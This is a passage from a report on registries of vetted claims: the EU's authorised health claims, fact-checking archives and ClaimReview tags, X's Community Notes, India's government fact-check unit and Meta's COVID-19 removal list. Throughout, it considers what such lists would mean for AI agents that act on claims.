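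## The European Union's register of permitted health claims

The European Union already keeps a list of the health claims that food companies may make. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006), a business may tell shoppers that a food is good for their health only if the EU has authorised that claim. The rule covers labels and advertisements for everything from breakfast cereal to herbal capsules, and applies to any wording that "states, suggests or implies" a link between health and a food or something in it. Parziale (2025), in *Health Claims on Botanical Substances Prohibited Pending Commission Evaluation*, notes that an unauthorised claim is unlawful whatever scientific literature supports it.

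### Claim types and the standard of proof

Claims reach the list under three provisions of the regulation. The examples of authorised claims below come from *Food labelling in the EU* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor.

| Provision | What the claim is about | Example | How it reaches the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | A substance's role in the body, mental functions, or weight and hunger | Calcium is needed for healthy teeth | National lists, due in January 2008 |
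| Article 13(5) | The same subjects, with new evidence or a company's own data | A spinach extract keeps people full for longer (not authorised) | A company's application |
| Article 14 | Lower risk of a disease, or children's development | Plant sterols lower cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease | A company's application |

Every claim needs "generally accepted scientific evidence", and the average consumer must be able to understand the benefit. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science. Its nutrition panel first checks that the applicant has defined the food or ingredient precisely. It then asks whether the claimed effect is beneficial and measurable in people, and finally whether eating the food causes the effect. The panel skips the third test if a claim fails either of the first two. It regards studies that give people the substance as essential for showing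 cause and effect.

EFSA only advises on what goes on the list. It sends its opinion to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has two months to put a draft decision to a committee of the member states. The Commission may weigh other factors, such as safety, but must explain why if it departs from EFSA's opinion. Once a claim is on the list, any company whose product meets the conditions may use it, except where the EU has protected an applicant's own data.

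### Three claims in the procedure

Companies may say that beta-glucan, a fibre in oats and barley, reduces the rise in blood sugar after a meal. This is an Article 13(1) claim, so it began on the national lists. EFSA had to accept that beta-glucan is a well-defined substance, that a smaller rise is beneficial and measurable, and that eating the fibre causes the reduction. The Commission and member states then authorised the claim. The entry can still change, and EFSA has since assessed a request to alter it in *Beta‐glucans from oats or barley and reduction of postprandial glycaemic responses*. It has also assessed a new application about the peak in blood sugar in *Oat beta‐glucans and reduction of postprandial glucose peak*.

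Mimer Medical had less success with Appethyl, a spinach extract that it says prolongs fullness after a meal. *EFSA rejects Appethyl health claim* (Hancocks, 2026) reports that EFSA found no evidence linking longer fullness to a beneficial physiological effect, so the claim failed the second test. Under the rules set out in EFSA's opinion, *Appethyl® as part of a meal prolongs satiety/reduces cravings after that meal*, the panel could not then judge whether the extract works. Appethyl may well keep people full, so an agent that treated unlisted claims as false would misread this result. The opinion is also not yet a refusal, which only the Commission can issue.

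The third claim concerned hydroxyanthracene derivatives, compounds found in plants such as senna and rhubarb. In 2013 EFSA accepted that they improve bowel function but warned about their safety. The member states asked for a full risk assessment, which was still unresolved in May 2020. The Commission later banned aloe-leaf preparations containing the compounds. NutraIngredients' *European supplement regulations to watch in 2026* (2026) reports that an EU court annulled the ban in November 2024 and the Commission's appeal suspended the annulment. A registry's keeper can therefore have good reason to leave out a true claim if acting on it might hurt someone.

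### From 44,000 submissions to 222 entries

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006 on nutrition and health claims* (2020) gives the early numbers. In 2008 the member states submitted about 44,000 claims, which the Commission merged into 4,637. Of these, 2,078 concerned plants and plant preparations ("botanicals" in the industry). The Commission was supposed to adopt the list of permitted claims by 31 January 2010 but adopted it in May 2012, with 222 claims about vitamins, minerals and other non-plant substances. Up to 2,337 other non-plant claims were not on the list at that point, some of them because the Commission was still considering them.

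By September 2010, EFSA had assessed 530 of the plant claims and found none supported. Most relied on traditional use, meaning that people had taken the plant for many years, and EFSA would not accept this without human studies. Companies and some member states protested that EU medicines law is more lenient. Under that law, a herbal medicine can qualify if people have used it medicinally for at least 30 years, including 15 in the EU, and its effect is plausible. The same plant could therefore qualify for a health statement as a medicine but not as a food. The Commission suspended the assessments that September to reconsider, leaving 1,548 plant claims unexamined.

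All 2,078 claims went onto an "on-hold" list, and they were still there in January 2026, more than 5,500 days later. The invented registry in the previous section took 180 days to correct an entry. EFSA had finished assessing 530 of the claims, but these were delayed because the Commission and member states could not agree on what should follow from its assessments.

### What companies could say in the meantime

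For most foods, a health claim is unlawful until the Commission approves it. But the Commission lets companies use claims that are on hold, including the 530 that EFSA had found unsupported. Companies do so on their own responsibility and must follow the regulation's general principles and national law. Some countries, such as Austria and Germany, expect companies to supply additional scientific data.

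A company can still ask for a separate decision on a plant claim. *Anxiofit‐1 and reduction of subthreshold and mild anxiety* reports EFSA's recent assessment of one such request, for an *Echinacea* root extract. But an unfavourable assessment leads to refusal and a ban, whereas a company that relies on the on-hold list can keep its claim without testing it. The hold therefore rewards companies for not testing their claims, which entrenches those claims.

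The list is also awkward to use because it identifies claims only by number. Companies told the Commission's evaluators that they struggled to match the numbers to plants, and many preferred national rules or guidelines from trade associations. An agent would have the same difficulty if a registry's entries didn't identify their subjects in a form it could match.

### The Novel Nutriology case

Novel Nutriology, a German company, sold a supplement containing saffron and melon juice extracts. It advertised the saffron as "mood-enhancing" and cited a 30-day study of 50 people, 77% of whom reported better emotional balance after two weeks. Participants in this open study knew what they were taking, so expectation could explain much of the result. A trade association demanded in October 2019 that the company withdraw its claims, and then sued.

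The argument for the company was that nobody can fairly require an authorisation that the Commission has stopped granting. Some German courts had accepted a version of this argument for general claims about well-being, but the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it in *Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV* (2025). Companies may not use a health claim about a plant substance until the Commission has finished examining it, unless the regulation's transitional rules cover the claim.

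If no member state had already authorised a claim about mood or another mental function, those rules require that the claim was used in line with national law before the regulation took effect and that an application was made before 19 January 2008. The company applied almost a year late for saffron and did not apply for melon juice. The judges added that the ban restricts advertising but leaves the supplement on sale, and that protecting health can justify even substantial economic harm.

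The headline of the Court's press release, *Advertising using health claims relating to botanical substances is currently prohibited* (2025), is broader than the ruling, because claims that meet the transitional conditions remain lawful. The delay therefore lets companies go on using a claim that met the 2008 conditions but makes them wait to use a new one, even though the two may be equally well supported. Parziale reports that the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought the Commission's inaction deserved criticism and might itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

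The ruling has not ended the hold. In 2023 the European Parliament had called for an urgent evaluation of the claims. That year HBW Insight's *European Commission Must Decide If ‘Traditional Use’ Can Break Botanicals Deadlock* reported on a paper for Parliament's research service in which Alie de Boer and Karin Lenssen argued that accepting evidence of traditional use could unlock innovation. Patrick Coppens of the trade group Food Supplements Europe told NutraIngredients that the auditors had asked the Commission to deal with the problem by 2027, but that agreeing on common rules was "likely to be impossible".

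EFSA is revising its guidance on plants. Nathanail (2026), in *Revision of the EFSA Botanicals Guidance*, reports that the work will start in the third quarter of 2026 and take about two years. The guidance will cover safety but won't settle whether traditional use can support a health claim. National authorities are still filling gaps themselves. Haslam (2026), in *Belgium outlines health claim rules that could classify supplements as medicines*, describes non-binding advice from the Belgian medicines agency on wording that could cause a supplement to be legally classified as a medicine.

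### Benefits and costs

The clearest benefit is a common rule. Before the regulation, 21 member states had no specific law on health claims for plants. Even the on-hold list limits which claims companies can make, and the European Commission's evaluators judged the list better for consumers than what came before. They could not measure how many false claims had disappeared or whether untested claims had harmed anyone. The share of new foods and drinks carrying nutrition or health claims fell slightly up to 2012 and changed little afterwards, but this does not show how many of the claims were true.

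Claims on herbal teas changed more. The tea industry estimates that about 80% of its products carried claims before the regulation, and by the time of the evaluation hardly any did. Many of the old claims had never reached the on-hold list. The rules also require companies to name the active substance, which they found hard to do for a whole plant. Some of the lost claims were probably true and some false, but nobody has determined which.

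Consumers may understand a claim differently from how the regulator intended when approving it. Research cited in the evaluation found that people gave more credit to claims about familiar or personally relevant nutrients, and read more into those claims than the words supported. Claims affected people's choices substantially in surveys and similar artificial settings, but less in real shops.

Companies complain most about the evidence they have to produce. Nutritional Outlook's *EU Botanical health claims are stalled, but for how long?* quotes a British trade association saying that providing it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for herbal companies. Parziale adds that foods may have mild effects on several parts of the body at once, which trials of one ingredient and one outcome can miss. Small firms may also be unable to afford the trials. Companies told the evaluators that uncertainty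 about the hold discouraged long-term investment, although they thought the rate of innovation had stayed about the same. Even so, sales of supplements roughly doubled between 2005 and the evaluation.

Makers of herbal medicines have the opposite complaint, that supplements can carry similar claims from the on-hold list without the cost of registering as medicines. Registrations of traditional herbal medicines peaked at 374 in 2011 and then fell, but a peak was likely anyway because 2011 was also the deadline for registering products already on the market.

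On evidence, the Commission answers that the regulation calls for assessment to the highest possible standard. In its reply to the auditors, also titled *Food labelling in the EU* (2024), it said that the member states had agreed to put the claims on hold and that the regulation's general principles still applied to them. However, on its web page *Evaluation of the Regulation on nutrition and health claims*, it accepts that the regulation's objectives are "not fully attained" and suggests exploring traditional use as evidence.

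Traditional use is weak evidence of a mild effect, because people who feel better after taking a herb might have recovered without it. It may still be worth something, but a yes-or-no list cannot record weak evidence. The United States permits some claims with a disclaimer about the quality of their evidence. Parziale notes doubts about whether consumers find such complex wording useful, but this matters less for AI agents, which could compare a grade for the evidence with their own threshold for acting.

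### Sellers and readers

The register shows that maintaining a list of individual claims involves merging duplicates, settling wording, attaching conditions and handling requests for changes. It also shows that the process can stall even when assessing claims is kept separate from deciding whether to permit them. A registry for AI agents that listed treatments one by one would involve similar work and could stall over similar disputes.

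The register restricts what sellers may say in advertising, and buyers don't have to consult it. If the saffron claim is true, the EU's refusal to let the company advertise it is a false rejection, but the capsules stay on sale and a customer who reads the study can still try them. The judges relied on this when they called the ban proportionate. If a registry barred shopping agents from acting on the claim, a customer who relied on an agent might never get the capsules, and the same mistake would do much more harm.

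A shopping agent also could not treat every lawful claim as credible, because it would then buy supplements based on claims that EFSA had assessed and found unsupported. It would have to distinguish authorised claims from those on hold, and check that the product met the conditions attached to the claim, such as the dose.

Enforcement could also be faster. The dispute over saffron took five and a half years to get from a warning letter to a ruling by the Court of Justice, whereas agents could apply a registry's verdict within seconds, even a provisional one that the keeper had never properly considered. The keeper would therefore need to decide in advance what agents may do with undecided claims, and for how long.

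## Fact-checking databases

Fact-checkers investigate public statements and publish a verdict on each, such as "false" or "mostly true". Their archives are close to a registry of individual claims, but most entries are claims that people should not believe, whereas the EU's register lists health claims that companies may make. The law generally doesn't require anyone to follow the verdicts, but platforms have used software to hide or demote posts that a fact-checker has rated false.

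### How an article becomes an entry

A fact-check is a news article, and software can't reliably tell which sentence states the claim and which gives the verdict. In 2015 a small group that included Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post came up with ClaimReview, a short piece of code that publishers add to the article's web page to label both. Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that houses the International Fact-Checking Network, reports more than 250,000 tagged fact-checks.

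DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, give an example from the US outlet PolitiFact. Facebook users had claimed that every McDonald's French fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's land. A tag for that article could look like this, using the fields that Search Engine Land's *A deep dive into the fact check structured data* explains:

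| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | The claim, in a short sentence | All McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland |
| reviewRating | The verdict | False |
| url | The address of the full article | A page on PolitiFact's own site |
| author | Who checked the claim | PolitiFact |
| datePublished | When the check appeared | The article's date |
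| itemReviewed | Further details of the claim | Facebook posts |

In its *Fact check* instructions, Google asks publishers to keep the claim under about 75 characters. The original was about 100 characters long, so someone has to shorten it, which can change its meaning before any software searches for it. Publishers also differ in how much they fill in. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), which draws on the experience of the British charity Full Fact, recommends linking entries to identifiers in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things, so that software can tell which "Gates" a claim is about. None of the fields in the table gives a date for reviewing the verdict or specifies what anyone may do based on it.

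### Matching a new statement to an old check

People rarely repeat a claim in the words that the fact-checker used. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, built a system that handles this in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns the new post and every checked claim into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The software ranks the checked claims by how close they are to the post.
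2. A language model reads the 50 closest and throws out those that aren't relevant.
3. It summarises the articles behind the rest.
4. It uses the summaries and the fact-checkers' ratings to label the post true, false or unverifiable.

The researchers tested the first step in 20 languages. Ranking by shared words put a correct fact-check in the top ten for 62% of posts on average, and the best embedding model did so for 84%. DeVerna and colleagues had an easier task. They searched PolitiFact's archive with the exact statement and its speaker, and the right article was in the top three results 96% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but paraphrasing in the posts probably explains much of the gap.

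The second step, in which a language model filters out irrelevant fact-checks, loses more of the relevant ones. The model with the best balance, Mistral Large, removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also 15% of the relevant ones. A much smaller model discarded 44% of the relevant ones. An agent that gets no match can't tell whether nobody has checked the claim or the software has missed an existing fact-check.

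Models can also mislabel a post when they have the right article. One of the researchers read 140 posts that the models had labelled wrongly. Of these, 27% lacked context that a reader would need to judge them. In 17% the model misunderstood the post or the fact-check, and in 16% the earlier steps had missed the relevant article. In another 12% the model used a rating in its own summary that differed from the fact-checker's rating. An agent could avoid this mistake by copying the verdict from the reviewRating field.

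A post can also mix true and false claims. An example from Vykopal and colleagues combined a false story about a 1918 flu vaccine killing 50 million people with a true statement about people having to wear masks or go to jail. A single verdict on the post would be wrong about one of the claims.

### Verdicts that age

A new statement can exactly match a fact-checked claim even when the verdict on that claim is out of date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the example of the claim that Alice is chief executive of Company X, which may be true in January 2025 and false a year later. Its benchmark therefore attaches a reference time to each claim whose truth can change. A registry could do the same, and an agent would then need to know when the fact-checker judged the claim and what time the new statement refers to.

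The evidence for a claim can change while the facts stay the same. Facebook used to remove posts claiming that people had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) recounts that Facebook began allowing these posts on 27 May 2021, because the idea that the virus came from a laboratory had started to attract serious attention. The reversal didn't establish that the claim was true, but it shows why a registry needs a verdict such as "unsettled". An agent that could choose only "true" or "false" would have been wrong to use either.

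Asking the matching software in plain language for recent fact-checks works poorly. When Vykopal and colleagues put a date range into the query, only 2% of the results matched those from an ordinary date filter. Such a filter is simple to build, because ClaimReview already has a date field. But it can exclude old verdicts on historical events that may still be correct, and it doesn't ensure that recent verdicts are right. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes giving older studies less weight and keeping them as background, which suits medicine better than history.

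### What language models gain from a database

In the largest of these tests, DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. The models rated the claims first with no help and then with summaries of the most similar articles in the archive. The answers were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It measures how well a model applies each label to all the claims that deserve it and no others, and it counts every label equally.

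Without help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The summaries raised scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given nine of them. Extra reasoning helped little. The models that improved with it gained an average of 0.06, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and adding the archive raised it by another 0.16. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better unaided.

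The size of the gain depends on how the researchers set up the test. The archive contained PolitiFact's article on every claim tested, including the verdict, so a model could succeed by finding the article and copying the label. This is a fair test of lookup, which is most of what an agent would need to do with a claim registry. It provides little evidence about how models handle claims that nobody has checked, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that results may be worse for breaking news.

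Vykopal and colleagues' test, which uses 1,000 posts in ten languages, is closer to ordinary use. Giving Mistral Large retrieved fact-checks raised its macro F1 from 0.27 to 0.63 across three labels, but it still made far more errors than in the PolitiFact test. Only 55 of the posts were true, so the averages for that label are based on few cases.

Lu and Setiawan show that such tests can also overstate a model's accuracy by including evidence published after a claim, which an agent deciding whether to act on a new claim would not have. On one benchmark, a model was right 78.2% of the time when it saw only evidence from before each claim's date, and 84.4% when it could also see later evidence. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the model having less evidence in the first condition. On a second benchmark, which contained little later evidence, there was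 almost no difference.

### What fact-checkers leave unchecked

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-documented programme that tied fact-checkers' verdicts to automatic action. Its software picked out posts that were likely to be false and put them in a queue, with viral posts first. Independent organisations could rate a post "false", "altered", "partly false" or "missing context". Meta then labelled the post, showed it to fewer people and, for the first two ratings, covered it with a warning screen. (It also kept a separate list of COVID-19 claims that it removed outright.)

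*Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes the queue of posts awaiting fact-checking. Meta told the Board that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of queued posts. It said most of the unreviewed posts weren't false, but gave no evidence. Meta also exempted politicians' posts from fact-checking on the grounds that political speech already gets more scrutiny than any other.

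Meta had a rule for undecided claims, which the EU's register of health claims handled badly. Meta could temporarily show a queued post to fewer people, especially if it was going viral. An agent could likewise postpone acting on an unchecked claim, but if fact-checkers never get to most of the queue, the agent also needs a rule for when to stop waiting.

Low coverage and imperfect matching compound each other. If fact-checkers have covered 10% of the false claims an agent meets (a hypothetical figure) and the software finds the right check 84% of the time, the agent will recognise 8.4% of them. Used as a negative list, the database would let the other 91.6% through.

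A fact-checking database would work worse as a list of permitted claims than as a list of prohibited ones, because fact-checkers seldom confirm that anything is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that 8% were "true". Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. People do want such confirmations. Wack and Warren sampled replies on X in which users asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok makes mistakes, but the figure barely changed when the researchers adjusted it using a second AI system's judgements on a sample.

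The news outlet Wisconsin Watch has shown that fact-checkers could publish more confirmations. It answers readers' questions with a yes or no, and 73.7% of its checks in the same data came out as true. A registry keeper who wanted a list of confirmed claims could start with the claims agents ask about rather than the falsehoods that spread furthest.

### How far fact-checkers agree

In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one in ten of the statements. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale, such as "half true" and "mostly false". In 2023, in the Harvard Misinformation Review, Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for checking rumours. After setting aside small differences in rating, they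 found one conflict among 749 matching claims.

The two findings are compatible. If one outlet rates a claim "half true" and another rates it "mostly false", Lim counts a disagreement, while Lee and colleagues discount such small differences. The studies also covered different kinds of claims. Lim studied politicians' statements, which are often partly true or depend on the choice of statistics, whereas many of the rumours that Snopes checks are entirely made up.

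Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they tend to prefer claims they can settle. Wack and Warren report a study in which three professionals rated 188 posts that X users had sent to AI assistants. The professionals agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, and Grok agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time.

These disagreements over middling ratings matter more for a claim registry than for a newspaper reader. Suppose an agent may act on any claim rated "half true" or better. If one outlet rates a claim "half true" and another rates it "mostly false", the first rating would allow the action and the second would block it, even though the two fact-checkers may have read the same evidence and differ only over emphasis. This is one more reason for a registry's keeper to relay the ratings and let each user set the threshold.

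Disagreement also makes appeals important. On Facebook, the managers of pages and groups could appeal a rating, but people posting from personal profiles could not. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta extend the right to those users, and that someone other than the original fact-checker hear each appeal.

### Delay and revision

Researchers at Indiana University who built Hoaxy, a tool for tracking misinformation, reported in 2016 that people typically shared fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after the false stories. Fact-checkers and others in Latin America told the Oversight Board that Meta's labels often arrived after a post had reached its audience. A late correction still has some value for people scrolling through a feed, but an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice within a minute gains nothing from a verdict the next day unless it can reverse the payment.

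The International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to have an open corrections policy, but there seems to be no general figure for how often they change a verdict. A low rate could mean either that the verdicts are sound or that nobody rechecks them. An agent using a copy of the database also won't see a correction notice added to the foot of an article, so it needs another way to learn of each correction.

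### Dependence on Meta and Google

Fact-checkers write the verdicts, but a few technology companies have paid for much of the work and decided who sees the results. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users, saying the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" (quoted in University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025).

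Earlier research found that PolitiFact rates Republicans' statements false about three times as often as Democrats'. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that nobody has established whether such gaps come from biased selection or from what politicians say. A registry's keeper would face the same accusation of bias and have the same trouble answering it, unless it also checked a random sample of claims.

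Google (2025) announced on 12 June 2025 that its search results would stop using ClaimReview and six other kinds of tag, because few searches used them and they no longer added much for users. It said the change would not affect page rankings. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita complained to Nieman Lab that Google had neither warned nor consulted the fact-checkers, who had supplied their work for free. Google has also stopped funding the Australian service AAP FactCheck, according to UTS.

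According to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, Google said in a report to the European Union that people there had seen its fact-check labels 120 million times in the first half of 2024. That can still be a tiny share of all search results, so both of Google's statements may be accurate.

Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) describes ClaimReview as "part of the plumbing of the internet". A ClaimReview tag gives a search engine the claim and the verdict. Without one, the search engine has to choose which text to display, and its choice can mislead readers. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* describes one such case. Beneath a link to Full Fact's article on the size of a recent march, Google showed a passage from deep in the page that made the march seem to be about the Iraq war, with more than a million people attending.

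ClaimReview survives because it is an open standard that any search engine or AI company may use. Poynter reports that some fact-checkers already use it to feed chatbots, and Kessler hopes it will find a new use in language models. The fact-checkers still have their archives, but they need someone to pay for new entries. A claim registry that relied on one or two AI companies for its money and users would be just as vulnerable if those companies withdrew, and agents would keep consulting its old entries after updates stopped.

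### India's government fact-check unit

Governments can pay for fact-checking too, and India's government tried to make the verdicts binding. In April 2023 it amended its internet rules so that it could appoint a unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the central government's business. Platforms would have to make reasonable efforts not to host anything the unit flagged, and those that ignored a flag would risk losing their legal protection from liability for what their users post.

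The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government answered that it was best placed to know the facts about its own business. It said that the rule did not apply to satire, opinion or criticism, that a platform could keep a flagged post up with a disclaimer, and that the courts would finally decide any dispute.

In January 2024, two Indian High Court judges disagreed on whether a rule making government fact-checks binding on platforms was constitutional. In March the government appointed the fact-check unit of its Press Information Bureau under the rule, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. A third High Court judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie that September. He held that the rule violated constitutional rights to equality and free speech and that its key terms were too vague, and the High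 Court then struck it down. The Bureau could still publish fact-checks, as it had since 2019, but could not bind platforms to them.

The government's main argument has some merit, and a claim registry would rely on a version of it. The pharmacy's agent trusts the drug regulator about recalls because the regulator issues them. But a government confirming that it issued a notice is different from a government ruling on whether a report of its own failures is misleading. A registry could accept official bodies as the final authority on their own formal acts, such as licences and recalls, but require independent evidence for claims about how well they perform.

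### Community Notes

X's alternative, Community Notes, has no official keeper. It began as Birdwatch in 2021 and went global under its current name in November 2022, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025). Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The rule is statistical. Chuai and colleagues give the formula that predicts the rating of note n by user u:

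predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is how generous this user is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. The product fᵤ × fₙ measures approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful the note seems across viewpoints, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

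Suppose 90 raters sit at −1 on the scale and 10 at +1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. All 90 on one side approve of note A and none of the 10 on the other side do. Note B wins over 70% of each side. Note A has 90% approval overall, but the formula fits its ratings with fₙ = −0.5 and iₙ = 0.2. Note B's ratings fit fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.4, so B scores higher despite its lower approval. (This leaves out a penalty in the real system that makes a high iₙ still harder to get.)

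It is difficult for one faction to capture X's Community Notes, but X displays few of the notes people write. Of the 437,396 notes in Chuai and colleagues' data, from November 2022 to July 2024, X displayed 10.0%. It later withdrew 30.2% of those as further ratings came in, so only about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up. Once X displayed a note, raters who shared its writer's views gave it more support and raters with opposing views marked it down more. X was especially likely to withdraw notes on health and politics. Such withdrawals would be a serious nuisance for an agent, because a claim could go from blocked to permitted without any change in the evidence.

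Wack and Warren's data include 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok about. Of these, 15.6% had received any note and 3.3% displayed one when the researchers collected their data. Half of the displayed notes took more than 7.3 hours to appear after the first question to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap, with 7,745 of 69,157 posts in common. Grok was faster, but only 30.4% of its answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link.

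Community Notes is also a negative list by design, because X's code prevents the public display of notes saying that a questioned post is not misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes, and raters marked them helpful more often than the critical notes, but X displayed none of them.

In July 2025, X began a trial that lets AI systems submit notes too, though people still rate them. Soham De and colleagues had earlier tested a related idea called Supernotes, in which a language model combines several volunteers' notes on a post into new versions and a second model picks the one most likely to win support across viewpoints. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time.

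Community Notes ratings on X measure whether readers find a note helpful, but a note can be clear and balanced in tone and still be wrong. AI writers could relieve the shortage of notes, but the already scarce raters would then have more notes to assess. If X let language models rate notes too, errors the models share could make a false note appear to have support from people with different views.

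## Content moderation lists

Community Notes has no keeper, but lists of prohibited claims and databases of known files do. Both are negative lists, and software enforces them. Meta used its list of about 80 claims about COVID-19 to delete posts from Facebook and Instagram from 2020 to 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a database of child sexual abuse images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded, keeps one of terrorist material.

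### Three tests for deleting a claim

Before the pandemic, Meta rarely removed false health claims and had never banned whole categories of them worldwide. In its request for the Oversight Board's opinion, Meta (2022) names two occasions when it removed such claims, both in 2019. It removed false claims about the polio vaccine in Pakistan after deadly attacks on vaccination workers, and nine "widely debunked hoaxes" during a measles outbreak in Samoa.

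That changed on 28 January 2020, when Meta decided to delete any claim that met three tests:

1. There is a public health emergency. Meta looked to the World Health Organization (WHO) first, and to local health authorities only if the WHO had made no assessment.
2. A leading global health organisation or a local health authority says the claim is false.
3. The same bodies say the claim can directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

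The WHO declared an emergency two days later. Meta said it would rely on bodies such as the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rather than judge truth or falsity itself. A registry keeper that relies on outside bodies in this way is also exposed to later changes in them, including political change of the kind the CDC has since gone through.

By 2022 Meta's list included claims that nobody had died of COVID-19, that 5G masts spread it, that vaccines cause magnetism and that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs. Entries ranged from the narrow claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment to the broad claim that "social/physical distancing does not help prevent the spread of COVID-19". Meta exempted jokes, political opinions, questions and accounts of a named person's own experience. These exemptions protect speakers, and an agent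 would need different ones. It has no reason to act on a false cure just because the author was joking, but it may need to pass a patient's account of a side effect to a doctor.

The harm test caused an early dispute. In January 2021 the Oversight Board told Meta to restore a French post that called hydroxychloroquine, taken with an antibiotic, a cure for COVID-19. The Board reasoned that readers could hardly act on the claim because the drugs need a prescription in France. Meta restored the post but kept the rule, because health authorities had told it that people who believe in a cure take fewer precautions. Both arguments are sensible, and their importance varies by country, but Meta insisted on one worldwide list. It said that under national rules, reviewers covering several countries would wrongly delete some posts, and would miss others because content crosses borders.

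### Who wrote the entries

In January 2020, Meta said publicly that it would remove claims that health organisations had flagged. The Oversight Board later read samples of Meta's correspondence with one health authority and found that Meta usually identified the claims itself, partly by monitoring its own platforms. The authority assessed these claims at Meta's request but did not choose or define them.

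In one exchange, Meta asked whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false, and whether it could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence for the claim. It also noted reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in teenage boys and young men. It concluded that unfounded fear of heart attacks or other heart conditions could lead people to refuse the vaccine.

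The reply contains a false claim and a true one that sounds similar, but an entry reading "COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks" includes only the false one. People who post about chest pain don't always distinguish heart attacks from myocarditis, and software that looks for text resembling the entry doesn't always either. Suppose a clinic's agent sorts incoming messages and has a rule to disregard claims that vaccines cause heart trouble. A mother writes that her 17-year-old son has had chest pain since his second dose three days ago. The agent may rule out the vaccine as a cause, even though a doctor would want to check for myocarditis. The agent would do better with the authority's full reply, which a registry could attach to the entry.

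The exchange also shows how broadly the harm test could apply. If refusing a vaccine counts as harm, true statements can cause harm too. Meta didn't delete true statements on this ground, but it showed some of them to fewer people. It lists "shocking stories" about vaccines among the posts it demoted, including "potentially true events" such as a death after vaccination. There is a reasonable case for this, because when billions of people receive a vaccine, some will die soon afterwards by coincidence, and a single story can't show what caused the death. But an agent that treated everything Meta suppressed as false would mistake some true statements for false ones. A claim registry would have to separate false claims from true but discouraging ones, and probably leave out the second kind.

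### 27 million removals

Meta enforced the list with automated classifiers in 19 languages, backed by human moderators. From March 2020 to July 2022, it removed 27 million posts and other items, or about 30,000 a day, and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal.

That is 4.8% of the removals, but it isn't an error rate, because many people never appeal and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. If Meta had reviewed a hypothetical 2.6 million appeals, it would have reversed itself in half of them. That rate might not hold for the other 24 million removals, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Some of the restorations may also have been mistakes.

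The figure also leaves out false posts that Meta's software missed. Meta told the Board that it had no general measure of how common COVID-19 misinformation was. For three weeks in March 2022, it estimated that posts about COVID-19 made up 1–2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States, and that about 0.1% of those COVID-19 views were of content that broke the rules. That is one or two of every 100,000 views of all posts. The rate could be this low because enforcement worked or because few people were still posting such claims.

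Meta could have estimated its error rate by having fresh reviewers judge a random sample of deleted posts. With 1,000 posts, an estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But reviewers who apply the list can only find out whether a post matched an entry. Neither their reviews nor appeals about matching can show whether the entry itself was right.

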